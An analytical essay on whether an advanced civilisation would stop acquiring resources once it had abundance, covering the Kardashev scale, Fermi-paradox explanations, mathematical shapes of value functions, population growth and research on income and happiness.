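# Would an advanced civilisation stop acquiring resources once it had abundance?

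## The claim and what it assumes

Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial life, and writers on the long-term future, disagree about whether an advanced civilisation would keep acquiring resources once it had plenty. One view is that it would stop. Its members would reach material abundance, a state in which everyone's present wants for energy, matter and manufactured goods take almost no effort to meet, and would then lose their motive for taking more. They would have no interest in expansion, which means using energy and matter from beyond their home planetary system. The opposing view is that acquisition would continue, either because somebody always has a use for more or because the few who keep acquiring end up holding nearly everything. The answer bears on what astronomers should look for and on what humanity's descendants might do.

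### The quantities involved

Humans used energy at an average rate of about 1.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts in 2025, based on the total supply of more than 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10<sup>18</sup> joules) reported in the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Sunlight reaches the top of Earth's atmosphere at about 1.74 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts (Ćirković, 2016), some 9,000 times as much. The Sun's total output is about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, or 20 trillion times human use. The Milky Way has an estimated 200 to 400 billion stars, most of them dimmer than the Sun.

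The usual yardstick for such quantities is the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. In the common reading, a Type I civilisation uses the power available on its planet, a Type II civilisation the output of its star, and a Type III civilisation that of its galaxy. Kardashev's own figure for Type I was only 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> watts, roughly what humanity then used. The astronomer Carl Sagan later moved Type I up to 10<sup>16</sup> watts and added decimals, so that each tenth of a point stands for a tenfold increase in power:

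K = (log<sub>10</sub> P − 6) / 10, with P in watts.

Ćirković uses this formula to place humanity at 0.72. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) gives about 0.67 because it sets Type II at the Sun's actual output instead of Sagan's round 10<sup>26</sup> watts.

A civilisation whose energy use grew steadily would move up this scale quickly by astronomical standards. World energy use grew by about 2 per cent a year between 1965 and 2022. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues, 2024) projects that at this rate human use would equal all the sunlight striking the planet by 2482. After another eleven centuries at the same rate, it would equal the whole output of the Sun. Further growth would then require energy from other stars. Anyone who expects a civilisation to stay around its own star must therefore expect its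 energy use to level off within a few thousand years, whatever the reason.

### The Fermi paradox

Much of the debate comes from attempts to explain why nobody has found aliens. Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues, "Where is everybody?" The Fermi paradox is that spreading through the galaxy seems easy, yet there is no sign that anyone has done it.

The case that a civilisation could easily spread across the galaxy rests on travel times. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, imagined ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light and set up colonies around the nearest stars, which then send out ships of their own. The frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years without pauses, or in twice that time if each voyage were followed by a pause of about the same length. Models with slower expansion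 give times between 50 million and a billion years. The galaxy is about 13 billion years old, and many of its stars formed long before the Sun.

Self-replicating probes make the case stronger. These spacecraft would mine material at their destination and build copies of themselves, which would travel on and do the same, so the senders would need to build only the first few. Vidal and colleagues stress that a single civilisation with such a programme would be enough to fill the galaxy. Hart concluded that humanity is probably alone in the galaxy. Vidal and colleagues reject that inference because people have barely begun to search for probes or traces of past visits.

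### Who has made the claim

Lack of interest in expanding is a standard answer to Fermi's question. In *The Fermi Paradox in the Light of the Inflationary and Brane World Cosmologies*, Gato-Rivera (2004) divides the answers into expansionist and non-expansionist ones, and lists three popular non-expansionist answers: interstellar travel is impossible, civilisations perish first, or advanced civilisations have "little or no interest in expanding". Hart had already discussed a version of the last answer as the Contemplation Hypothesis, in which advanced beings devote themselves to spiritual matters and ignore space.

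Kopparapu and colleagues quantified the idea by assuming that 75 gigajoules a year per person is enough for a high standard of living, since earlier research had found that human well-being may peak at about that level. Ten billion people would then need 750 exajoules a year, which present-day solar panels could supply from about 3 per cent of Earth's land. Thirty billion people would need 8.9 per cent of the land, and would still use less than a two-thousandth of the sunlight that defines Type I in their calculation. They infer that a civilisation with a stable population might never need to expand, and that a galaxy-spanning one may not exist. However, their allowance is frugal, close to today's world average. The calculation therefore shows how much energy and land people would need if they shared the present level of consumption equally, but not whether they would be content with that.

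Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979, and Corbet takes this as a hint that a civilisation with a fairly stable population has no strong reason to climb the Kardashev scale. Corbet also expects technology to plateau and explorers to grow bored with what their probes find.

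An older paper, *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008), makes the most ambitious version of the claim. It contrasts an "empire" that spreads without limit with a compact "city-state" that perfects its use of what it has. Ćirković argues that living things fill every niche they can reach because natural selection made them so, and that neither life nor intelligence has that tendency inherently. In his view, the drives to breed and colonise lose their basis once a civilisation's members are uploaded minds or robots. He expects such beings would still watch the galaxy closely, with large telescopes and small probes, but would have little reason to own it.

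These writers agree that expansion is not the natural default, but they differ widely on where it would stop. Kopparapu and colleagues see no need for a civilisation to reach even Type I. Ćirković's city-state uses all the energy of its planetary system, which makes it a Type II civilisation, and it may also fetch some resources from neighbouring stars. It would stop only once it used about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> times as much power as humanity does now.

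Kardashev (1985), in *On the Inevitability and the Possible Structures of Supercivilizations*, takes the contrary view. He assumes that civilisations have "no inner, inherent limitations" on the scale of what they do, and that they will always meet problems that call for more activity. His supporting argument resembles mathematical induction. Given any project, engineers could always work out how to run another with twice the mass, power and stored information. This argument addresses only whether the larger project is feasible. To explain why anyone would want it, Kardashev merely asserts that larger problems will keep turning up.

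Kardashev considered six possible futures for civilisations. He gave complete colonisation of space a subjective probability of zero, since the colonists would already have reached Earth, and gave 60 per cent to many civilisations merging into one compact object. A civilisation could acquire resources without spreading out. One that gathered enormous amounts of matter and energy into one place would count against the claim just as an empire of colonies would.

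### Losing the desire, lacking the means, holding back

People often confuse three explanations for why a civilisation stays small. Its members may no longer want more resources, they may want more but be unable to get them, or they may be able to get more but choose to go without, even though this leaves them somewhat worse off.

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, propose that exponential growth may be impossible to sustain, so civilisations either slow down or collapse before they fill the galaxy. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, groups this proposal with the compact city-state, and both predict that we would observe much the same thing. The causes are nearly opposite, though, because Haqq-Misra and Baum's civilisations run short of resources, while the city-state has all it wants.

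In *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018), Mullan and Haqq-Misra list a change of interest as one possible answer to the paradox, but they favour another, that the civilisations that last are those that restrain themselves from growing in ways that would destroy them. Corbet's argument also involves some restraint, because a civilisation keeps its probes at home partly out of fear that they might turn dangerous, and so gives up knowledge it would have liked to have.

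A civilisation might stop acquiring resources because it can't get more, because it restrains itself, or because its members no longer want more. If it can't get more, better engines or cheaper energy could make further acquisition possible. Restraint leaves the temptation in place, so someone has to keep enforcing it on less scrupulous members. A civilisation whose members have truly lost the desire needs neither obstacles nor enforcement, and only in this case does abundance itself end acquisition.

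### Four premises

The claim that abundance ends acquisition needs all of the following to be true.

1. Members' wants for resources level off.
2. Nothing else gives them a reason to acquire more.
3. Both of these hold for every part of the civilisation that is able to expand.
4. They go on holding for as long as expansion remains possible.

Premise 1, that wants level off, is the part most defenders argue for, and the solar-panel calculation is a good example. It requires members to have satiable values, which means they gain little or nothing from resources beyond some modest amount. If their values were linear, twice the resources would be worth twice as much to them, and the premise would fail.

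Premise 2 needs more attention than it gets. Kopparapu and colleagues conclude only that civilisations may not have to expand "for reasons of subsistence". People who have every comfort might still want a second home for their species in case the first one fails. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that once machines design, build, launch and repair probes by themselves, a distant archive or seed colony would take few resources and would insure against extinction. The ageing of stars might be another reason to leave, but Ćirković replies that a dead star's gravitational field holds at least ten times as much usable energy as fusion released during its life, so an efficient civilisation could stay where it is. That may remove ageing stars as a reason to leave, but other hazards remain, and any one good reason to expand is enough to refute premise 2.

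Premise 3 shifts the question from the typical member of a civilisation to the exceptional one. In *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel*, Nielsen (2017) observes that if only 1 per cent of the more than seven billion people then alive took an interest in fast interstellar travel, seventy million would set out. Evidence that 99 per cent of a civilisation was content would therefore do little to show that it would stop acquiring resources. The outcome depends on whether the discontented have the means to go, and automation reduces the number of people needed to launch a probe.

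Hart's objection to the Contemplation Hypothesis bears on premise 4. Even if the inhabitants of a planet of Vega were absorbed in meditation in 600,000 BC, their descendants in any later millennium might have had other interests. In *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, Gros also questions whether a civilisation once bent on expansion would stay so for ever. These two changes of interest differ in their effects if self-replicating probes are possible, because a brief interest in expansion is long enough to launch a few, and the probes may carry on after their makers have lost interest.

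Premises 3 and 4 also compound each other. Suppose a civilisation contains n groups able to expand, and each has the same small, independent probability p of starting to expand in any given millennium. The probability that none has started after t millennia is (1 − p)<sup>nt</sup>. With ten groups, a one-in-a-thousand chance per millennium and a million years, this is about 1 in 22,000. Real groups share a culture and influence one another, so assuming independence makes this figure too low. A defender can also answer that a mature civilisation brings p down to zero, but that requires something that holds everywhere and permanently, which is a much stronger condition than general contentment.

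Hart argued that lack of interest could explain an empty sky only if it held for every species in the galaxy at every stage of its history, which he found implausible. Corbet concedes that the weakest part of the argument may be that it needs all civilisations to refrain from sending self-replicating probes. This objection is much weaker against the claim that some civilisations, or even most, would stop. Hart accepted that humanity's descendants might meet a few that never chose to travel.

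### Two senses of optimisation pressure

Critics of the claim often appeal to optimisation pressure, and the phrase covers two processes that threaten different premises.

Optimisation can mean one agent's search for ever better ways to reach its goals. An agent of this kind, whether a person, an institution or a machine, keeps searching after its ordinary wants are met, and more energy or matter would often make its success more likely or more secure. This challenges premise 2, that nothing besides unmet wants gives a reason to acquire, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a similar reply. Depending on the agent's goals, the same search can also favour staying small. Ćirković calls the city-state "optimization-driven" because, past a certain size, delays and noise in communication make a civilisation less efficient.

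The phrase can also mean selection among many agents, in which types that spread or copy themselves faster come to make up more of the population, whether or not anyone intends it. Even if nearly all members are content and have no reason to acquire anything, selection will still favour the few who differ, provided that they pass on their difference and that expanding lets them multiply. Selection therefore threatens premise 3, that no part of the civilisation is an exception, and premise 4, that the contentment lasts. Ćirković expects selection to end once minds are no longer biological, since uploaded minds have no genes to pass on and face no serious threats. Yet the same passage describes minds that copy themselves easily and send the copies between galaxies. If the copies inherit a taste for travel, selection can act on them without genes.

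Selection can favour staying at home over expansion. Sagan and the astronomer William Newman, whom Nielsen quotes, imagined a society of people who had become effectively immortal. Spaceflight would be more dangerous than staying at home, so the adventurous would die off, leaving people with a deep passion for long life and a civilisation committed to stasis. This outcome depends on most of the travellers dying. If some survive and found settlements that grow, their temperament spreads with the settlements, and the cautious majority at home becomes a shrinking share of the whole population.

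## How the value of resources can level off

The value of resources can level off in several ways, not all of which would make a civilisation stop acquiring them. Each additional unit may be worth less than the last but always something, or there may be a specific amount beyond which more resources add nothing. Writers who say that returns "diminish" often don't specify which they mean.

### Four shapes of value

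Let R be the resources a civilisation uses, measured in multiples of its home star's power output. R = 1 is the full output of one star, and R = 10<sup>11</sup> is the output of a hundred billion stars, roughly a galaxy. Let V(R) be the value its members place on having R. Four simple formulas for V(R) cover most positions in the debate.

| Shape | Value V(R) | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | R | 1 |
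| Logarithmic | ln R | 1/R |
| Bounded | R/(R + k) | k/(R + k)<sup>2</sup> |
| Threshold | R/T up to R = T, then 1 | 1/T up to R = T, then 0 |

With linear value, the hundred-billionth star is worth as much as the first. With logarithmic value, each doubling adds the same amount, so going from one star to two is worth as much as going from fifty billion to a hundred billion. The marginal value shrinks towards zero, but the total has no ceiling. Bounded value has a ceiling, here 1, and k is the amount of resources at which value is half the ceiling. More resources bring value closer to the ceiling, but it never reaches it. Threshold value reaches its ceiling at an exact amount T, and further resources add nothing.

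Linear and satiable values lead to different choices in a double-or-nothing gamble. Suppose a civilisation with one star can bet it for a chance to win a second. If its values are linear, it should accept whenever its chance of winning is above a half. It should keep accepting such bets, even though after ten bets at 51 per cent it would have only about one chance in 840 of still owning anything. If its value is bounded, with k at a millionth of a star's output, it should accept only if the chance of losing is below one in two million. If it has threshold value and has already reached T, it has nothing to gain and should refuse any real risk.

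Many people find the linear answer fanatical. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, gives a starker case. On a linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed utopia confined to the solar system. Reactions to cases like this are a main reason to think that value is bounded.

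But the gamble only tests how much a civilisation would risk for more resources, and one that refuses it may still want more. If a civilisation's value is logarithmic in its resources, it should refuse double or nothing at any odds short of certainty, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Yet it would always accept another star as a gift. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value wealth of w dollars at 1 − e<sup>−0.01w</sup>. Such a system would choose a 51 per cent chance of $394 over a 50 per cent chance of the entire universe, but all else equal, it would still prefer more money to less.

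### Returns that grow more slowly than any root

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) gives the most developed recent argument that civilisations stay small because the value of resources levels off. Economists usually call returns diminishing whenever marginal value falls, but Vallstrom objects that this definition includes functions that barely curve. For example, the marginal value of x − e<sup>−x</sup> keeps falling, but only towards 1, so for large x the function is almost a straight line.

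Under Vallstrom's stricter definition, a function has diminishing returns if, for every whole number n, it eventually grows no faster than a constant multiple of the nth root, x<sup>1/n</sup>. The square root and even the hundredth root fail this test, while the logarithm passes. The idea comes from computer science, where a task counts as feasible if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Because roots are the inverses of powers, returns diminish in this sense when the resources needed grow infeasibly fast as the benefit rises, meaning faster than any fixed power of the benefit. If value is logarithmic, for instance, reaching a value of v takes e<sup>v</sup> units of resources.

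A short theorem supports the definition. If f has diminishing returns, and further work on its results is described by a function g that grows no faster than x<sup>k</sup>, then the combined function g(f(x)) still has diminishing returns. The proof is that f grows no faster than any root, so for any n it grows no faster than x<sup>1/(kn)</sup>, and raising that to the power k gives x<sup>1/n</sup>. Feasible further work therefore can't stop returns of this kind from diminishing. Even the fifth power of a logarithm, for example, grows more slowly than every root. But squaring a square root gives a straight line, which is why Vallstrom does not count roots as intrinsically diminishing.

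Vallstrom then argues that the benefits of material resources do behave like this, citing studies that find well-being rises with the logarithm of income and others that find falling returns to research. Another example is redundancy. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Vallstrom calls these returns logarithmic, but they are bounded and approach their limit very quickly. If p is one half, the chance that twenty attempts all fail is less than one in a million.

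The other half of the argument is that abundance favours cooperation. A hunter-gatherer with a large haul gains little from the last portion, so she loses little by sharing it, and the person she feeds may feed her when she finds little herself. Vallstrom expects the same evolutionary pressure to make old civilisations, including machine civilisations, more considerate as they grow richer. They would then need a good reason to do anything with as large an impact as becoming a Type III civilisation. Because the benefits keep diminishing, Vallstrom suggests that there may on the whole be "no incentive to for instance colonize entire galaxies".

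The theorem is sound, but it doesn't establish this conclusion. Logarithmic, bounded and threshold value all satisfy the definition, yet they imply different choices about whether to take another star. The definition also applies only as resources grow without limit, while a galaxy is finite. A civilisation that valued every star equally up to the trillionth, and placed no value on any beyond that, would have diminishing returns in Vallstrom's sense and would still take every star in the Milky Way.

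Whether a low return is worth pursuing also depends on the resources needed to obtain it. Vallstrom's own appendix suggests that settling a galaxy would take few resources. It describes an algorithm in which the next site settled is always the nearest unsettled one, measured along the route. With probes that weigh only a few grams, the plan takes about 500,000 years, close to Hart's estimate for colony ships. If probes take few resources to send, even a small benefit could justify sending them.

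### Marginal value against marginal cost

Suppose a civilisation that uses R gives up an amount c of resources in one period, and in return has an extra amount G in a later period of equal length. If it weighs the two periods equally, expansion is worthwhile when

V(R + G) − V(R) > V(R) − V(R − c).

The left side is the value gained and the right side is the value given up. Suppose a civilisation already uses all of its star's output, so that R = 1. It could gain another 10<sup>11</sup> stars by building a self-replicating probe, which would use a millionth of the home star's output. Suppose also that its members are halfway to satisfaction at k = 10<sup>−6</sup>, which is also a millionth of the star's output, or about twenty million times the power humanity uses today. The table adds a second bounded curve, of the kind Forethought proposes for AI systems, and assumes that a civilisation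 with threshold value passed T long ago.

| Shape | Value gained | Value given up | Worth expanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> | Yes |
| Logarithmic | about 25 | about 10<sup>−6</sup> | Yes |
| Bounded, R/(R + k) | about 10<sup>−6</sup> | about 10<sup>−12</sup> | Yes |
| Bounded, 1 − e<sup>−R/k</sup> | e<sup>−1,000,000</sup> | 1.7 times as much | No |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |

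The logarithmic civilisation gains 25 million times what it gives up, so the probe would be worth sending even if it had only one chance in 20 million of working. The first bounded civilisation has far less to gain, since it already has 99.9999 per cent of all the value it could ever have. Its gain is still a million times its loss, because the probe uses only surplus resources, which are almost worthless to it. Making its members easier to satisfy, which means a smaller k, shrinks the gain and the loss by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at about R/c.

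The main weakness in arguments from diminishing returns is that, if a civilisation expands by using the same resources it expects to gain, abundance lowers the value of what it uses as well as what it gains. People who have so much that another star would mean almost nothing to them will also hardly miss the resources they use to fetch it.

The second bounded curve is an exception because it approaches its ceiling so fast that the small amount of resources used on the probe matters more than everything still to be gained. Forethought's AI system, with its value of 1 − e<sup>−0.01w</sup>, behaves the same way. However rich it already is, it should accept a fair coin toss between winning the universe and losing a fixed sum only if the sum is below about $69. For the civilisation in the table the result is close, and two later periods of enjoyment would make up for the resources used on the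 probe. If the probe used a hundred times more, making up for them would take about 10<sup>43</sup> periods. A civilisation can therefore stop without reaching an exact plateau, but only if its value flattens exponentially and the probe uses more than the small amount of resources over which its members become satisfied.

A civilisation might keep expanding even if extra resources had no value to it beyond some threshold. Past that point, it gains nothing from more stars but also loses nothing by spending its surplus on probes. It is therefore indifferent, and may expand on a whim or because a single member asks to. To stay at home reliably, it needs some reason not to expand.

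Such a reason would have to be a cost that members don't pay in surplus resources. If each new star yields one unit, costs c in resources and also does harm worth d, a civilisation should stop roughly where

V′(R) × (1 − c) = d,

with V′(R) standing for marginal value. Now low marginal value does matter, because it no longer shrinks both sides. With d at 10<sup>−10</sup>, the logarithmic civilisation would stop at about ten billion stars and the first bounded one at about a hundred. Effort is a familiar cost of this kind, and it is one reason why rich people pass up small sums. Forethought points out, however, that falling marginal value does not by itself imply falling motivation. A curve of value describes which gambles an agent would accept, and leaves open how hard it would work for a small gain. People tend to mind the effort, but a machine might not.

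Vallstrom's argument is strongest when read this way. Consideration for others, or reluctance to disturb a galaxy, would be a reason not to expand, however easy probes were to build. Diminishing returns would mean that the civilisation had little to gain by ignoring that reason. But it would then stop acquiring resources because of cooperation. Abundance would have made it easy to stop, but the civilisation would still want more.

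The moral theories that Forethought examines suggest another possible cost of this kind. Suppose that good things count towards a ceiling, that bad things such as suffering count separately without any limit, and that a small, fixed share of all resources always produces bad things. Making a large civilisation larger then adds almost nothing to the good but keeps adding to the bad. If one part in ten billion goes wrong, the first bounded civilisation should again stop at about a hundred stars. Forethought uses these theories to show how nearly flawless a very large civilisation would have to be, but they also give people with satiable values a positive reason to stay small, provided that growth can't be made harmless.

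Even an impatient civilisation could still have reason to send a probe to the nearest star, although the benefit would come long after the resources were spent. The star is about four light-years away, so a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive in about forty years. If the civilisation valued each year 1 per cent less than the year before, a benefit at that point would still count for about two-thirds of its full value. At the same rate, a benefit would be discounted by a factor of a million after about 1,400 years, and settling the galaxy would take hundreds of times longer. But for the first bounded civilisation, the nearest star alone would provide about 300,000 times the value of the resources used for the probe. The settlers there would then face a similar choice about the next star.

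### Linear value

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the classic statement of linear value. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Each star could then support 10<sup>25</sup> minds, and the supercluster 10<sup>38</sup>. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10<sup>38</sup> potential lives, or about 10<sup>29</sup> a second. Bostrom also estimates the loss without assuming that minds can run on computers. With ten billion biological humans around each star, it is still more than 10<sup>13</sup> potential lives a second.

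This value is linear if we assume that one person's happiness counts for no less because many others are happy too. Twice as many stars can support twice as many people, and so twice as much value. Forethought's *Better Futures* adds that this holds best on very large scales. As a small society grows, its returns may rise through specialisation and trade, or they may fall. But the universe looks much the same everywhere at large scales, so one more large region can support about as much value as the last.

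Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of never settling other galaxies matters more than settling them quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less value than a one-percentage-point reduction in that risk would gain. People with linear values might therefore stay at home for a very long time to make sure they survive, and an observer could mistake them for people who were content with what they had.

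Vallstrom rejects utilitarianism, the best-known theory with linear value, partly because old civilisations seem not to follow it. If they did, they would presumably have colonised Earth or intervened here to relieve suffering. This argument assumes that such civilisations exist, so it can't also be evidence that nobody has seen them because they are content rather than absent.

Even people who accept linear value might find in practice that resources have falling returns. *Better Futures* gives the example of someone who wants to maximise the chance of producing infinite value. They would try the most promising methods first, so each later attempt would add less to that chance. But returns would fall in this way only for that unusual aim, and Forethought doubts that they would fall much, because such a person might still want as much infinite value as possible.

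A bounded value can also behave like a linear one, and this may be more common than the reverse. According to *No Easy Eutopia*, this depends on what the bound applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe already contains a vast number of other civilisations, one civilisation can change the total only slightly. Over such a small change, a smooth value curve is almost straight, so a hundred billion stars add almost exactly a hundred billion times as much value as one star. Value levels off within a civilisation's reach only if its members care about the difference they make themselves, regardless of what exists elsewhere, and the ceiling on the value of that difference is low. Forethought considers such values somewhat implausible as a moral theory, but people could still hold them.

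### Adding members

Even if each person's wants are limited, a civilisation's total demand could still grow because its population can. At the frugal allowance that Kopparapu and colleagues give each person, the Sun's whole output would satisfy about 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> people. A population of ten billion could grow to that size without anyone wanting more than each person did before.

The effect holds however quickly each person's wants level off. Suppose that each of N people gets an equal share R/N of the resources and that a person's well-being is the logarithm of that share, with one unit just enough to make life worth living. Total well-being is then N × ln(R/N), which reaches its maximum of R/e when N = R/e, where e is about 2.72. Doubling the resources therefore doubles the maximum total. Value is linear in resources for the civilisation even though it is logarithmic for each person,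 because the civilisation can spend new resources on new people instead of giving more to those who are already comfortable.

But the calculation assumes that somebody wants the total to be as large as possible. Satisfied people may see no point in creating others. Vallstrom notes that the number of births worldwide peaked in 2012 and that demographers expect the human population to shrink within a few generations. Forethought grants that people today do not intuitively see a larger society as better, all else equal. So the population will grow only if its members value new lives, which is itself a linear value, or if some of them multiply regardless of what the rest prefer.

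Bostrom also doesn't assume that each person's own wants level off for good. He accepts that Bill Gates does not seem much better off than many people with far less money. But future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom sees no clear reason why their benefits must fall off sharply. In the bounded formula, new technology could raise k, and people who had been nearly satisfied would then be far from the ceiling again.

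### Mixed values

Most people care about several things, so they are less likely to reach a point where more resources add no value. Bostrom observes that leaving the stars unused would still be an enormous loss if only a significant part of what matters increased linearly with population. Other valuable things, such as diversity, might become harder to increase as a population grows.

A mixed value shows how small that part can be:

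V(R) = R/(R + k) + εR.

Let k and ε both be one millionth. At one star, the satiable part contributes 0.999999 and the linear part 0.000001, so members would reasonably describe themselves as having modest wants. At a million stars, the two parts are equal. At 10<sup>11</sup> stars, the satiable part is still just under 1, while the linear part has reached 100,000. Decisions change much earlier than the totals do, because they depend on marginal value. The two parts already have equal marginal value at one star, and the linear part's is a hundred times greater at ten stars.

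The part of a civilisation's values that is linear in resources need not be moral. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of people who collect "galaxies like stamps", and notes that billionaires give only a slightly larger share of their wealth to charity than the middle class. Nor does every member need to have linear values. If a civilisation divides its surplus among its members, or lets them trade, those with satiable values will give up what they don't need for little in return, and most of the surplus may pass to the few who always have a use for more.

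Much depends on how one compares the two parts. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* considers a person who gives equal credence to three moral theories, one with unbounded value and two with a ceiling. Suppose this person scores futures under each theory from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best future that humanity could achieve. A guaranteed utopia confined to the solar system then scores 0.8 on each theory with a ceiling and almost nothing on the unbounded one, for an average of about 0.53. The linear part does not dominate on this scale, because the utopia secures more than half of the value at stake even though one-third of the person's credence favours filling the universe.

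Forethought objects that the scale depends on an irrelevant fact, the size of the reachable universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that it was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would then have had to cut the weight of each star on the unbounded theory more than a billionfold, which seems absurd. And a low weight protects the modest utopia only when expanding would put it at risk. If people can send probes using a surplus that nobody wants, they lose nothing on the other theories, so even a minute weight on linear value is enough to favour sending them.

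## What people want more of as they grow rich

A civilisation's total demand for resources levels off only if the amount each member wants and the number of members both stop growing, or if one shrinks as fast as the other grows. Among humans, the only case we can check, people have kept consuming more but had fewer children as they have grown richer over the past two centuries.

### Keynes's forecast

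The best-known prediction that people would one day have enough is in John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He expected living standards in the leading economies to rise to between four and eight times their 1930 level within a century. He distinguished absolute needs, such as food, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only because meeting those needs would put them above others. Keynes accepted that relative needs may be insatiable, since the standard to beat rises with everyone's wealth. But he thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, in the sense that they would rather put further effort into something other than earning.

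Keynes concluded that, without major wars or a large increase in population, humanity could be close to solving its economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, within a hundred years. He feared that people bred to strive would be miserable with nothing to do, so he suggested a fifteen-hour week of three-hour shifts to share out the remaining work and keep everyone occupied. He did not mean it as an estimate of how much work would remain.

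Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, separates the essay's prediction of a rapid rise in productivity from its prediction of a sharp fall in the working week. The productivity prediction has done well. Output per person in Britain and the United States is now four to six times its 1930 level, despite a world war and a quadrupling of the world's population. But the prediction about working hours has failed, since private-sector employees in the United States, including part-timers, still work about 34 hours a week on average.

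Perhaps most workers never became as rich as the average suggests. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off have taken most of the gains in productivity since then. But if that were the whole explanation, people with high incomes should have plenty of free time. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found that employed American adults with higher incomes reported a greater shortage of time for what they were doing. The sample leaves out anyone rich enough to have stopped working, so it can't show how many do. Still, those who keep working don't seem to be using their extra income to get more free time.

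Keynes expected that some people would still "blindly pursue wealth", but that everyone else could stop applauding them. His own arithmetic suggests that withholding applause might not be enough to limit their wealth. Queen Elizabeth I invested about £40,000 of the treasure that Francis Drake took from Spain in 1580. Keynes calculated that, growing at 3¼ per cent a year, this sum would have become about £4 billion by 1930, the value of all Britain's foreign investments. That rate assumes that the owners spent half of their returns and reinvested the rest. Even without applause, a few families who kept this up in an otherwise contented society could come to own much of it.

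He also thought it would remain reasonable to pursue wealth for other people after it had stopped being reasonable to pursue it for oneself. There were plenty of poor people to help in 1930. People in a civilisation with material abundance would still have this motive after satisfying their own wants, but the beneficiaries would have to be outsiders or people not yet born.

### Does satisfaction stop rising with income?

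Keynes could only guess when people would feel they had enough. Researchers have since surveyed millions of people. Some surveys ask them to evaluate their lives as a whole, and others ask how they feel now or felt yesterday.

Average life satisfaction rises with national income even among rich countries. *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2013) compared output per person with life satisfaction in 155 countries, using polls in which respondents placed their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. A doubling of output per person went with a gain in satisfaction of about 0.17 standard deviations among countries below $15,000 per person and about 0.47 among countries above it, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of answers within a country. This is evidence against the view, once held by many economists, that satisfaction levels off after people have met their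 basic needs, usually at an income between $8,000 and $25,000 a year.

The same researchers compared richer and poorer people within 98 countries. The line was steeper for household incomes above $15,000 in 61 countries and less steep in 37. In an American poll from 2007, 64 per cent of people with household incomes of $50,000 to $75,000 were very satisfied with their lives, compared with 90 per cent of those at $150,000 to $250,000. Everyone above $500,000 was very satisfied, but there were only eight of them in the sample.

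Jebb, Tay and colleagues reached a different answer in *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world* (2018), using data on more than 1.7 million people. They fitted curves that could bend at particular incomes, and found that life evaluation stopped rising at about $95,000 and emotional well-being at $60,000 to $75,000. In some regions, people with incomes above the turning point rated their lives slightly lower. Purdue University's *Money buys happiness only to a certain point* quotes the research team's suggestion that the highest incomes may bring drawbacks.

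Even if these turning points are real, they support the claim less than they seem to, because they came at higher incomes in richer regions. People's bodily needs are much the same everywhere, so a fixed need for food, shelter and comfort would not produce this pattern. More likely, people judge what is enough partly by what others around them have. A region's turning point would then keep rising as the region grew richer, and its people might never all reach it.

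The emotional plateau may also come from how researchers measured emotion. A 2010 study by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton found a similar plateau at about $75,000. Killingsworth points out that both studies relied on yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Over 70 per cent of the poorest group's answers already registered the highest possible level of positive feeling, and well over 80 per cent did at high incomes, so the scale had little room to record improvement. Killingsworth instead prompted 33,391 employed American adults through their phones at random moments and collected 1.7 million reports on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Well-being rose with the logarithm of income at almost exactly the same rate below $80,000 (0.109) as above it (0.110). This criticism does not apply to the $95,000 turning point for life evaluation, which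 people rated on a scale with many steps.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked through their disagreement, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found a plateau in the phone reports, but only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people. Their unhappiness eased as incomes rose to about $100,000 but hardly at all beyond that, perhaps because money can't relieve the miseries that remain, such as bereavement or depression. Among the happiest 30 per cent, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

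All of these differences are small. Median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

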